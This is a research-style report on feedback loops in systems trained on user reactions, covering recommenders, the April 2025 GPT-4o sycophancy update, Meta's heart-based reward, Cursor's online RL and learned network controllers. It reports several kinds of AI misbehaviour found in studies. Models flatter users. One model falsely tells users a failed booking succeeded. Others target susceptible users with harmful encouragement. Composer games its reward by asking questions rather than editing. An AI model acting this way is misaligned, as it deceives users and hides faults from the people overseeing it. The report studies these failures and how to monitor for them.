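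A real company cannot observe users' tastes directly, so it would have to estimate them from clicks. When the researchers did this, their model still ranked the policies correctly, but it estimated ordinary RL's score by users' original tastes at 1.28, when the true score was −0.08. A monitor that relied on these estimates would have understated the problem for the policy that most needed attention.

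Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that learned a more unpleasant strategy. The recommender, a Q-learner, chose 30 articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. In the simulation, showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later. The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of each sequence to identify a user's side, show mostly opposing articles in the second quarter, and show articles from the user's own side in the second half. It did not use this strategy on centrists, for whom it would not have worked.

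The harmful strategy earned only slightly more reward than a simple rule that picked at random for ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learner kept settling on the harmful strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. It also suggests that a platform could forbid the strategy and lose almost no reward.

The researchers built all of these simulations so that an algorithm could change users. The results therefore show what an algorithm may do with that ability, but not how much real users can be changed. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Real tastes may be harder to change than simulated ones, or they may change in ways that no simulation includes.

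A recommender can also raise its score by changing which users stay. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, users who disliked what they saw came back less often, and after a few hundred steps the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Average engagement can rise this way even if nobody's tastes change. A company that surveys only its current users would miss everyone who had left.

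Not every change in taste is harmful. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people often consent to having their preferences changed, as when somebody wants to learn to like jazz. It proposes finding out which changes users would welcome. That seems better than penalising every departure from their original tastes, but it requires asking them, because clicks don't reveal this.

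### When a penalty fades

A platform that notices harm may penalise the policy for recommending the content responsible. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) studies what can happen afterwards if the harm arrives late and the penalty is temporary. Items spread through a simulated network of 250 nodes, some in a sensitive region, and the harm signal arrived 50 steps after the exposure that caused it. The test ran for 500 steps, removed the item for 200, then reset the visible conditions and reintroduced the same item with the policy frozen.

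Under a policy trained with delayed penalties, the item's peak reach on its second showing was 1.01 times its original peak. Adding a record of past harm to the policy's inputs lowered this ratio only slightly, to 0.98. Hiremath's alternative leaves the policy unchanged and makes the network less likely to carry items into places where harm has occurred. This cut the ratio to 0.33 and kept 82% of the normal reward. When Hiremath lifted the restriction for the second showing only, the ratio rose to 0.91.

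The first result is nearly true by definition, since a frozen policy will behave the same way again under the same conditions. The work is also one author's simulation, in a manuscript that still contains an unfinished reference. The restriction could entrench a mistake if the harm signal flagged the wrong content. The test is still useful, because a lack of dashboard alerts after a penalty does not show that the problem is gone. An operator could reintroduce a harmless stand-in for the problem content some weeks after a fix and check whether it spreads as before.

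### Audits of the two halves of the loop

Researchers outside YouTube have looked for runaway loops in the real system, mostly in political content. Separating the loop into two parts resolves the apparent conflict between their results. The first part is how much the recommendations change when a user's viewing history changes, and the second is how much the user's viewing changes when the recommendations do. The loop gain is the product of the two.

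Suppose that watching 10 percentage points more partisan content raises that content's share of recommendations by 7 points, and that a 10-point rise in its share of recommendations raises viewing by 3 points. The gain is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and by the formula given earlier, the effect of a steady outside push would grow to only 1.27 times its original size. If an automated account played whatever the same recommender suggested, a 10-point rise in recommendations would raise viewing by the full 10 points, so the gain would be 0.7 and the effect would grow to 3.3 times its original size.

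Audits with automated accounts, known as sock puppets, mainly measure the first half. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon and colleagues, 2022) used 100,000 of them. Each watched videos of one political leaning, then recorded its homepage and followed a trail of "up next" recommendations. The recommendations leaned towards the account's politics, particularly for accounts on the right, and became more extreme along the trail. In the version published in 2023, channels that the team classed as problematic never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, but about 36% of the accounts encountered at least one.

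*Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) stresses that researchers need to give accounts a viewing history before an audit can observe personalisation and the loop it creates. An audit with blank accounts mostly measures what YouTube shows to viewers with no history. Researchers still run such audits with automated accounts. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes one whose accounts were set to the Kyrgyz language and run from inside Kyrgyzstan.

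Browsing panels record what real people do, so they capture both halves of the feedback loop. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tracked 1,181 US adults in 2020 for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). About 6% watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Most of these viewers already subscribed to the channels or to similar ones, and many arrived through links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the videos to people who did not subscribe. This is evidence against a loop that drew in ordinary viewers during the study period, but it cannot show how the heavy viewers first became interested in such videos.

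*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2023) combined the two methods, using the browsing histories of about 88,000 US users. Groups of bots first watched the same videos as a real user. One bot then continued with that user's choices, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation. The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real user, and the difference was largest for heavy partisans. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while the homepage recommendations took longer.

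This conflicts less directly with the sock-puppet audit than it seems to, because the two studies use different baselines. For example, 60% of the videos a strongly partisan viewer chooses might be partisan, compared with 40% of YouTube's recommendations to that viewer and 5% of its recommendations to a neutral account. Haroon and colleagues would compare the 40% with the 5% and correctly find bias, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues would compare it with the 60% and correctly find moderation. The studies also used different definitions of problematic content.

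Timing may also explain some of the disagreement. YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and all of these studies use data from after that change, so they provide little evidence about the recommender that Chen, Beutel and colleagues described in 2018.

Testing the second half of the loop requires an experiment with people. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a purpose-built site that looked like YouTube. They altered the mix of real YouTube recommendations so that some participants saw balanced choices and others saw slanted ones. Across more than 130,000 altered recommendations, they found no consistent effect on participants' policy views. Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence among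 the four studies, but it covers only brief exposure. An experiment of this length would not detect a loop that adds a tiny amount each day for two years, and the researchers acknowledge that academic studies can detect only effects above a certain size.

### Why nobody has isolated the RL component

YouTube's recommender used RL and learned in batches from its own deployment data. Some people encountered extremist videos through recommendations, but no published study shows that a feedback loop changed users' views or that RL made such a loop worse than another algorithm would have.

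Several programs nominate videos for a YouTube page and another model ranks them, but outsiders see only the finished page and can't tell which program was responsible for a particular video. A recommender trained by ordinary supervised learning would also show football to football fans and partisan videos to partisans. The audits therefore tested YouTube as a whole, and their results would have been the same without RL.

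YouTube could run the missing test by randomly assigning users to two policies with the same reward, one trained to maximise it for the next response and the other to maximise its total over several hours. Each policy would learn only from its own group, unlike in most of the 2018 tests, and the groups would stay separate for months. Both groups would then see the same random selection of videos, so any difference in what they chose would come from the users. If tastes had changed more in the group with the longer horizon, that would be the first direct evidence that RL changes tastes in a deployed product. The same design would suit chatbots that learn from their users' ratings.

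Researchers without access to YouTube could try a small version, perhaps sooner than they could get the company's data under the EU's Digital Services Act. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a video site for experiments where researchers can replace the recommendation policy without changing anything else. A study of a few hundred volunteers over a few weeks might detect a change as fast as the one from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example, but not one that takes years.

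## Language-model products trained on their users' reactions

Users can rate a chatbot more directly than viewers can rate a recommender. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for its answers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after training it partly to earn thumbs-up ratings. The new version praised poor ideas, fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call excessive agreement with users or flattery of them sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

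### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice from 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, gives a timeline. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

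OpenAI makes such an update by training a pre-trained model on examples of good answers and then using RL with several reward signals. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

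Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. Three separate changes each raise the weight on users' ratings by 0.05, starting from 0.20.

| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (before) | 7.40 | 6.60 |
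| 0.25 (any one change) | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| 0.35 (all three) | 6.95 | 7.05 |

An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would see the honest answer win every test. These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its weights or a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on RL from human feedback (RLHF), shows that this kind of training makes sycophancy worse when flattering answers are more common among the model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose a model flatters in 20 of every 100 answers and training favours the 10 that score highest. The rate moves from 20% towards 40% if 4 of those 10 flatter, but falls if only 1 does. The paper also derives a correction that stays as close as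 possible to the usual result of training without letting sycophancy rise above its starting level. A company would have to measure sycophancy to apply it.

Sycophancy may begin before a model is trained on feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in models that had only been pre-trained, and a later test that did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. But the April update changed a model already in use, so something in that round of training made sycophancy much stronger, whatever its origin.

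### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour gave good results, as did a trial with a small number of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI trialled several candidate versions. One, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

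The trial was not an independent check, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. A flattering model was therefore likely to do well.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, OpenAI released the model because users liked it, despite the unease of the people responsible for judging its manner. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

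Changing a model's tone can also affect its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. A complaint about tone can therefore be early evidence that a model has become less accurate.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer an optional early trial, and publish the known limitations of even small updates. In its April notice, OpenAI also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if users come to regret flattery, but a longer horizon also increases the reward a system can get by changing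 its users, as the simulated recommenders showed.

### A loop that ran through retraining

GPT-4o's feedback loop ran through periodic retraining rather than live learning, and OpenAI had released five major updates since May 2024. OpenAI stopped the loop after only one round with the new reward signal. Ratings of the flattering version could have made the next version more flattering, but OpenAI did not say in either account whether it kept those ratings.

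The user trials formed another loop, like the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied. OpenAI could select for flattery by keeping the version that brought people back, even if no reward signal measured whether they returned.

Going back a version did not fully solve the problem either. The restored model, GG, dated from late March, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. The pressure that had favoured HH continued. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a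 goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

A much faster loop runs within a single conversation and needs no training. A user states a belief, the model supplies supporting examples, and the user replies with more confidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested this with people trying to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. If the examples come from the user's guess rather than the true rule, even a perfectly rational person becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. Participants who talked to an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident, on average, between the first and third rounds.

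### Harm to users

The best-documented effect of the April update is that it annoyed users, who complained immediately. One user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" received a reply that the idea had potential. The update was in use for only a few days, and no study has isolated its effect on users' beliefs or health.

Much graver harm has occurred among ChatGPT's users over a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, before the update. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users in a given sample showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. The estimate measures how common such signs are, and many of the people showing them would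 have been ill anyway.

By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) describes a case in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that GPT-4o confirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

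This case is unusual because OpenAI has confirmed that it used reinforcement learning. The model was not learning in real time. People were harmed while using ChatGPT, but the link between those harms and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is plausible but unproven.

### What later studies found about flattering models

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, so the problem was not confined to one OpenAI release. The models also sided with the writers of Reddit posts 51% of the time when the forum's community had judged those writers to be in the wrong.

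In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or one that pushed back. The flattering model was about as agreeable as leading commercial systems. People who talked to it rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. In an earlier draft by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people rated the flattering model's quality 9% higher. In separate tests with written scenarios, neither the warmth of the reply nor whether people thought a human had written it made a difference.

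Those effects followed a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested repeated use, assigning 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral model, or to no model. Those given a model had 12 sessions over three weeks. The title states the main result. If people who find time with friends more effortful then use the chatbot more often, a growing share of its ratings would come from users who like flattery.

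The most direct evidence on using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

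Users gave above-average ratings even when they had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it, but well below-average ratings when they had sent a message the model wrote for them and regretted it. Thumbs ratings can therefore reveal harms that users have noticed, but training on them may reward the model for harms that users haven't noticed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. This one was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 difficult prompts and used the preference model to choose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. That is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but such a reward would do little to remove the behaviour from a model that already showed it.

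### Manipulation aimed at two users in a hundred

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such training could lead to much more extreme behavior. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to users simulated by other language models, which also gave the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and began another round.

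Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, it encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence and would approve of the encouragement.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy setting susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. This would barely change an average across all users. For example, if approval among ordinary users stays at 70% during training while approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 50% to 90%, overall approval goes from 69.6% to 70.4%, which looks like a small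 improvement.

Mixing in safety data, even as three-quarters of the training material, did not reliably remove the behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and none at all when only 2% of users were susceptible, because the test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

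These users were simulated, and their descriptions usually made the susceptible ones easy to spot, for instance by implying that they were gullible. Williams and colleagues say that the result holds without such an explicit cue. They also found similar behaviour in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small by current standards. Since then, the GPT-4o update has shown that feedback from real users can push a product towards flattery, and the Claude data have shown that real users reward some harmful conversations. Nobody seems to have published evidence that a deployed chatbot learned to single out susceptible people, but by the arithmetic above, a company that monitored only averages would miss such behaviour.

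### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

A test at Meta involved real users of its chatbot, who can press and hold a message to add a heart and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict hearts and used the prediction as an extra reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

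| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart when they are ending a friendly chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model had learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes repeatedly to a user who had no intention of leaving. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a small example of a proxy failure, because a heart usually marks a good conversation, but the model learned to bring about the point in a chat when people give one.

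Counting goodbyes would have exposed the fault long before anyone could tell whether the training had worked. At the higher weight, hearts rose from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies, while goodbyes rose from 720 to 2,800. If replies are independent, detecting the rise in hearts at the usual threshold for statistical significance takes roughly 110,000 replies per version, while detecting the rise in goodbyes takes about 300. However, someone has to know to count the word "bye". Han and colleagues reviewed the model's responses by hand, and their table of training examples shows why it is worth checking what the reward data favour before training starts.

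### Cursor Tab and the value of showing nothing

Cursor's code editor runs the same kind of loop many times faster. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with the Tab key or ignores, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion is worth

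0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average. The model therefore does best by speaking up when p is above 25% and staying silent otherwise. The real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion, without which the model could score well by offering only trivial ones.

The algorithm estimates how to improve the policy from that policy's own suggestions, which are out of date after an update. Cursor therefore collects fresh reactions to each new version, and keeps the cycle to two hours or less. YouTube's engineers dealt with the same problem by reweighting old data.

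The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, then for every 100 suggestions the old model made, programmers accepted 30 and rejected 70. The new model made 79, of which they accepted about 30 and rejected 49. The benefit was almost entirely fewer interruptions. Behdin and colleagues cite these figures in their case for live learning. But the comparison is between a new model and an old one, so it doesn't show whether the new model would have got worse if Cursor had then frozen it.

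### Composer learns to ask instead of edit

Cursor trains Composer, its agent for whole coding tasks, on users' sessions. According to Jackson and colleagues, each five-hour training cycle uses billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from these sessions, and Cursor tests the new version before releasing it. In a live comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

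Composer also found a subtler exploit than the broken tool calls described earlier. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wanted the model to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses containing an edit began to drop steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. It has not published the new formula.

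Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing. This works well for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a programmer who asks Composer for a change and gets a question back still doesn't have that change. One possible fix is to penalize needless questions. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0, the model should edit only when its chance of success is above 50%. If a needless question scores −0.4 instead, the model should edit whenever that chance is above 30%.

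A quality score would not have revealed this fault, and might have improved. Suppose Composer makes one edit on each of 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones, or 70 edits in total. If it stops attempting the hard tasks, the share of edits that users keep rises to 90%, but the number falls to 45. For the same reason, Cursor's 2.28% improvement is hard to interpret without the edit rate for the same period.

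Frequent releases also make a slow decline easy to miss. If each version edited 5% less often than the one before, a test against the previous version would show only a small dip. At one release every five hours, the edit rate would be down by 23% after a day and by more than 80% after a week. Detecting the decline requires comparing each version with a fixed reference, such as last month's version.

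Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is riskier in live training but more likely to be noticed, since real users with work to do will object, and each exploit then serves as a bug report. In simulated training, they say, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) suggests that monitoring can help in simulated training too. The model had to rebuild features removed from a program, and in one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Automated monitoring agents helped the engineers find and diagnose this behavior.

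The argument about users applies better to code than to conversation. A programmer finds out within the hour that a requested change is missing, but someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a quarrel may never find out, and gives the reply a thumbs-up. That is why users in OpenAI's trial favoured the faulty model, while Cursor's users gave a usable warning.

Cursor's engineers also had a rough idea of how often a coding agent ought to edit, so a falling rate looked wrong. There is no such figure for how often a chatbot ought to agree, because that depends on how often its users are right. A test for sycophancy therefore needs either cases where the answer is known, such as the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used, or a method that works without known answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a benchmark of the second kind, called ELEPHANT,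 which gives a model both sides of the same moral dispute, each as if from the user. A model that agrees with both sides cannot be right both times, so nobody has to judge which side is right. The models tested agreed with both sides in 48% of cases.

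## Network optimisation: data traffic, mobile networks and ride matching

Network software gets feedback faster than a chatbot does. A computer sending a video receives data within a fraction of a second on whether the video data arrived and how long it took, without needing a user's rating. But some of the delay comes from the computer's own traffic and some from everyone else's, and it cannot directly separate the two. Software that moves phones between mobile cells and the system that matches Lyft's drivers with riders have the same difficulty separating their own effects from outside ones.

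### How a sender learns its rate

Data crosses the internet in small packets, and the receiver acknowledges the ones that arrive. When senders together exceed what a link can carry, packets wait in a queue, and the network drops packets once the queue is full. Congestion control is the part of a sender's software that sets how fast it sends. Nobody coordinates the senders, and each receives acknowledgements only for its own packets. CUBIC, the standard method in Linux, raises the sending rate until a packet is lost and then cuts it sharply.

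CUBIC reacts in the same way to losses that have nothing to do with congestion, which are common on mobile links. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, trained a small neural network called Aurora to do better. Aurora adjusts its rate at regular intervals, and its reward is

10 × throughput − 1,000 × delay − 2,000 × loss

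where throughput is in packets per second, delay is in seconds, and loss is the proportion of packets that never arrive. Aurora trained on a simulated link that it had to itself. In later tests it coped with links more than 20 times as fast as those in training. *Fair-Aurora* (2026), a comparison of ways to make Aurora share better, puts its use of a varying link's capacity at 93%, nearly 30 percentage points above CUBIC's.

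Those results come from a single sender. The reward counts only Aurora's own throughput, so taking bandwidth from another sender increases it. Suppose Aurora and a conventional sender share a link that carries 500 packets a second. The conventional sender halves its rate whenever it loses packets. The delay is 50 milliseconds, or 150 when the queue is full.

| | Aurora's rate | Other sender's rate | Packets lost | Aurora's reward |
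|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 250 | 250 | 0% | 2,450 |
| Aurora speeds up | 400 | 250 | 23% | 2,465 |
| Other sender halves its rate | 400 | 125 | 4.8% | 3,564 |
| Other sender halves it again | 400 | 62.5 | 0% | 3,950 |

Flooding the link does not lower Aurora's reward even at first, because the extra throughput makes up for the delay and loss. Once the other sender has backed off, Aurora's reward is 61% higher than before. Jay and colleagues had warned that if Aurora trained alongside TCP, the family of protocols that includes CUBIC, it might learn to cause packet loss just to make TCP slow down.

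### Several learned senders on one link

None of these studies observed Aurora using that trick, but they found that it shared bandwidth very poorly. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (2024), Liao, Tian and colleagues ran several Aurora senders over one link and found that Aurora left no bandwidth for competitors. *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control* (2021) reports that two Aurora senders in a simulated data centre never settled at stable rates.

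Orca, a later design, leaves the moment-to-moment adjustments to CUBIC and uses RL to correct them at intervals. Its designers expected it to inherit CUBIC's fairness. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, put two Orca senders on an emulated link, where real software sends real packets over an artificial network. With a medium-sized queue, one sender consistently got more than twice the bandwidth of the other. Two CUBIC senders split the bandwidth much more evenly. When four Orca senders shared a link with a 200-millisecond round trip, some got almost nothing. Liao and colleagues think that Orca's RL component suppresses the reaction to packet loss that CUBIC's fairness depends on.

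Their own system, Astraea, includes fairness and stability in its reward. Two to five senders train together on one link, and a central program with data from all of them calculates a shared reward. Once in service, each sender relies on its own measurements. In a test with three senders, Astraea averaged 0.991 on the Jain index, where 1 means equal shares. Two senders with a 2:1 split still score 0.9, so a monitor should also track the ratio of the largest share to the smallest.

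Mazilu and colleagues found Astraea fair for round trips of 10–140 milliseconds, the range it had trained on, and less fair beyond that. With four senders and a 200-millisecond round trip, the sender that started first kept far more than its share of the bandwidth. Liao and colleagues had reported good fairness at 200 milliseconds. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that the original test network partly explains that result, because the published settings switch on fair queuing, in which the link itself divides bandwidth evenly and makes almost any policy look fair.

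Astraea also had trouble distinguishing congestion from other changes. When the researchers changed the link's bandwidth and delay every ten seconds, it achieved less than half of the best possible throughput. Astraea takes the shortest delay it has seen as the delay of an empty network and treats any extra delay as a sign of a queue. If the route gets longer, it slows down to clear a queue that doesn't exist. CUBIC performed best in this test, although random packet loss slowed it badly and barely affected the learned senders.

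Conventional methods can be unfair too. With small and medium queues, the latest version of Google's BBR took two to three times as much bandwidth as the average CUBIC sender. When two BBR senders shared a link unevenly, Mazilu and colleagues could trace the problem to the second one leaving its start-up phase too early, whereas they could offer only plausible explanations for the learned senders.

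The neural networks in these tests had frozen policies. Liao and colleagues advise against letting each sender keep learning while in use, because the senders would develop different policies, with unpredictable effects on fairness. They suggest that a network's administrator retrain one model from time to time and distribute it to everyone.

Vivace, an older method without a neural network, adjusts its sending rate by live trial and error, and the right loop gain for it depends on the network. With a 120-millisecond round trip, it barely reached fair shares before the test ended. Larger steps fixed that but made it unstable when the round trip was 12 milliseconds.

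Newer designs give the learned part less freedom. According to Mazilu and colleagues, Jury's neural network proposes a range of rate changes and a separate calculation picks one. Jury reportedly stays fair well outside the conditions it was trained on, but its code was not available for independent testing. ORC keeps learning while in use but works alongside BBR, an arrangement meant to stop it from trying anything that would do worse than BBR alone. All of the unfairness described here occurred on test networks, and none of these studies measured harm to internet users.

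### Two load balancers that undo each other's work

A mobile network hands a moving phone over to another cell when that cell's signal has been stronger by a set margin for a set time. An operator can relieve a busy cell by adding an offset to the comparison, so that phones near its edge move to a quieter neighbour. If the settings are too sensitive, a phone bounces between two cells, which engineers call ping-pong. Each handover uses radio capacity, and a badly timed one can break the connection.

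Suppose one cell has 300 users and its neighbour has 200. A controller that moves half the gap, 50 users, balances them exactly. If two controllers read the same figures and each moves 50 users without accounting for the other, the cells end up with 200 and 300. In the next round they move 100 users back, and the gap keeps alternating between +100 and −100.

Moving one user changes the gap by two, so if n controllers each move a number of users equal to a fraction f of the gap, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − 2nf. This factor is the loop gain.

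| Controllers | Each moves | Loop gain | Gap after 1, 2 and 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half the gap | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | a quarter | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.6 | −60, +36, −22 |
| 2 | half | −1 | −100, +100, −100 |
| 3 | half | −2 | −200, +400, −500 (one cell is empty) |

Testing either controller alone would find nothing wrong. A dashboard of hourly averages would also show no problem, because the average gap over two rounds is zero. A count of handovers would reveal the problem immediately. Making the controllers take turns with fresh readings would also reveal it, since the second would find no gap and do nothing.

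*Data-driven Method to Ensure Cascade Stability of Traffic Load Balancing in O-RAN* (Zou, Tang and Guo, 2025) derives a condition under which loads settle across a whole network. Each radio unit must tend to return to its target load on its own, and any two neighbours must respond equally strongly to a difference in their loads, with load moving from the busier unit to the other. In a simulation of 12 units, a policy that broke this condition made demand move back and forth among three of them. When the policy was changed to meet the condition, the loads on all the units settled.

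However, the mathematics assumes that units adjust continuously, in which case the two controllers in the example would close the gap twice as fast without overshooting. They overshoot because they act in steps on old readings, so an operator would also have to check the size and delay of each adjustment.

### Conflicts between apps in Open RAN

Two controllers acting without information about each other are a realistic risk in an open radio access network (Open RAN). Operators have usually bought the radio part of a mobile network from one supplier, but Open RAN standards let them mix several. A central controller runs apps called xApps, which come from independent developers and act on timescales from 10 milliseconds to 1 second, according to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026).

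*Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) explains the standards' three types of conflict. In a direct conflict, two apps set the same parameter differently, for example by assigning one user to different cells. In an indirect conflict, they change different parameters that affect the same thing. For example, if one app tilts an antenna while another changes a cell's offset, both shift the boundary where phones hand over between cells, and the boundary can fluctuate heavily as the apps react to each other. An implicit conflict is harder to see. It can arise when one app improves service for certain users while another is meant to reduce handovers.

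Adamczyk and Kliks point out that an app may misjudge the effect of a command that another app has just overridden. This is worse if the app learns, because the mistake then becomes part of its policy. *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025) notes that the standards require developers to train and validate a model offline before publishing it. However, two apps that have each passed validation can still conflict.

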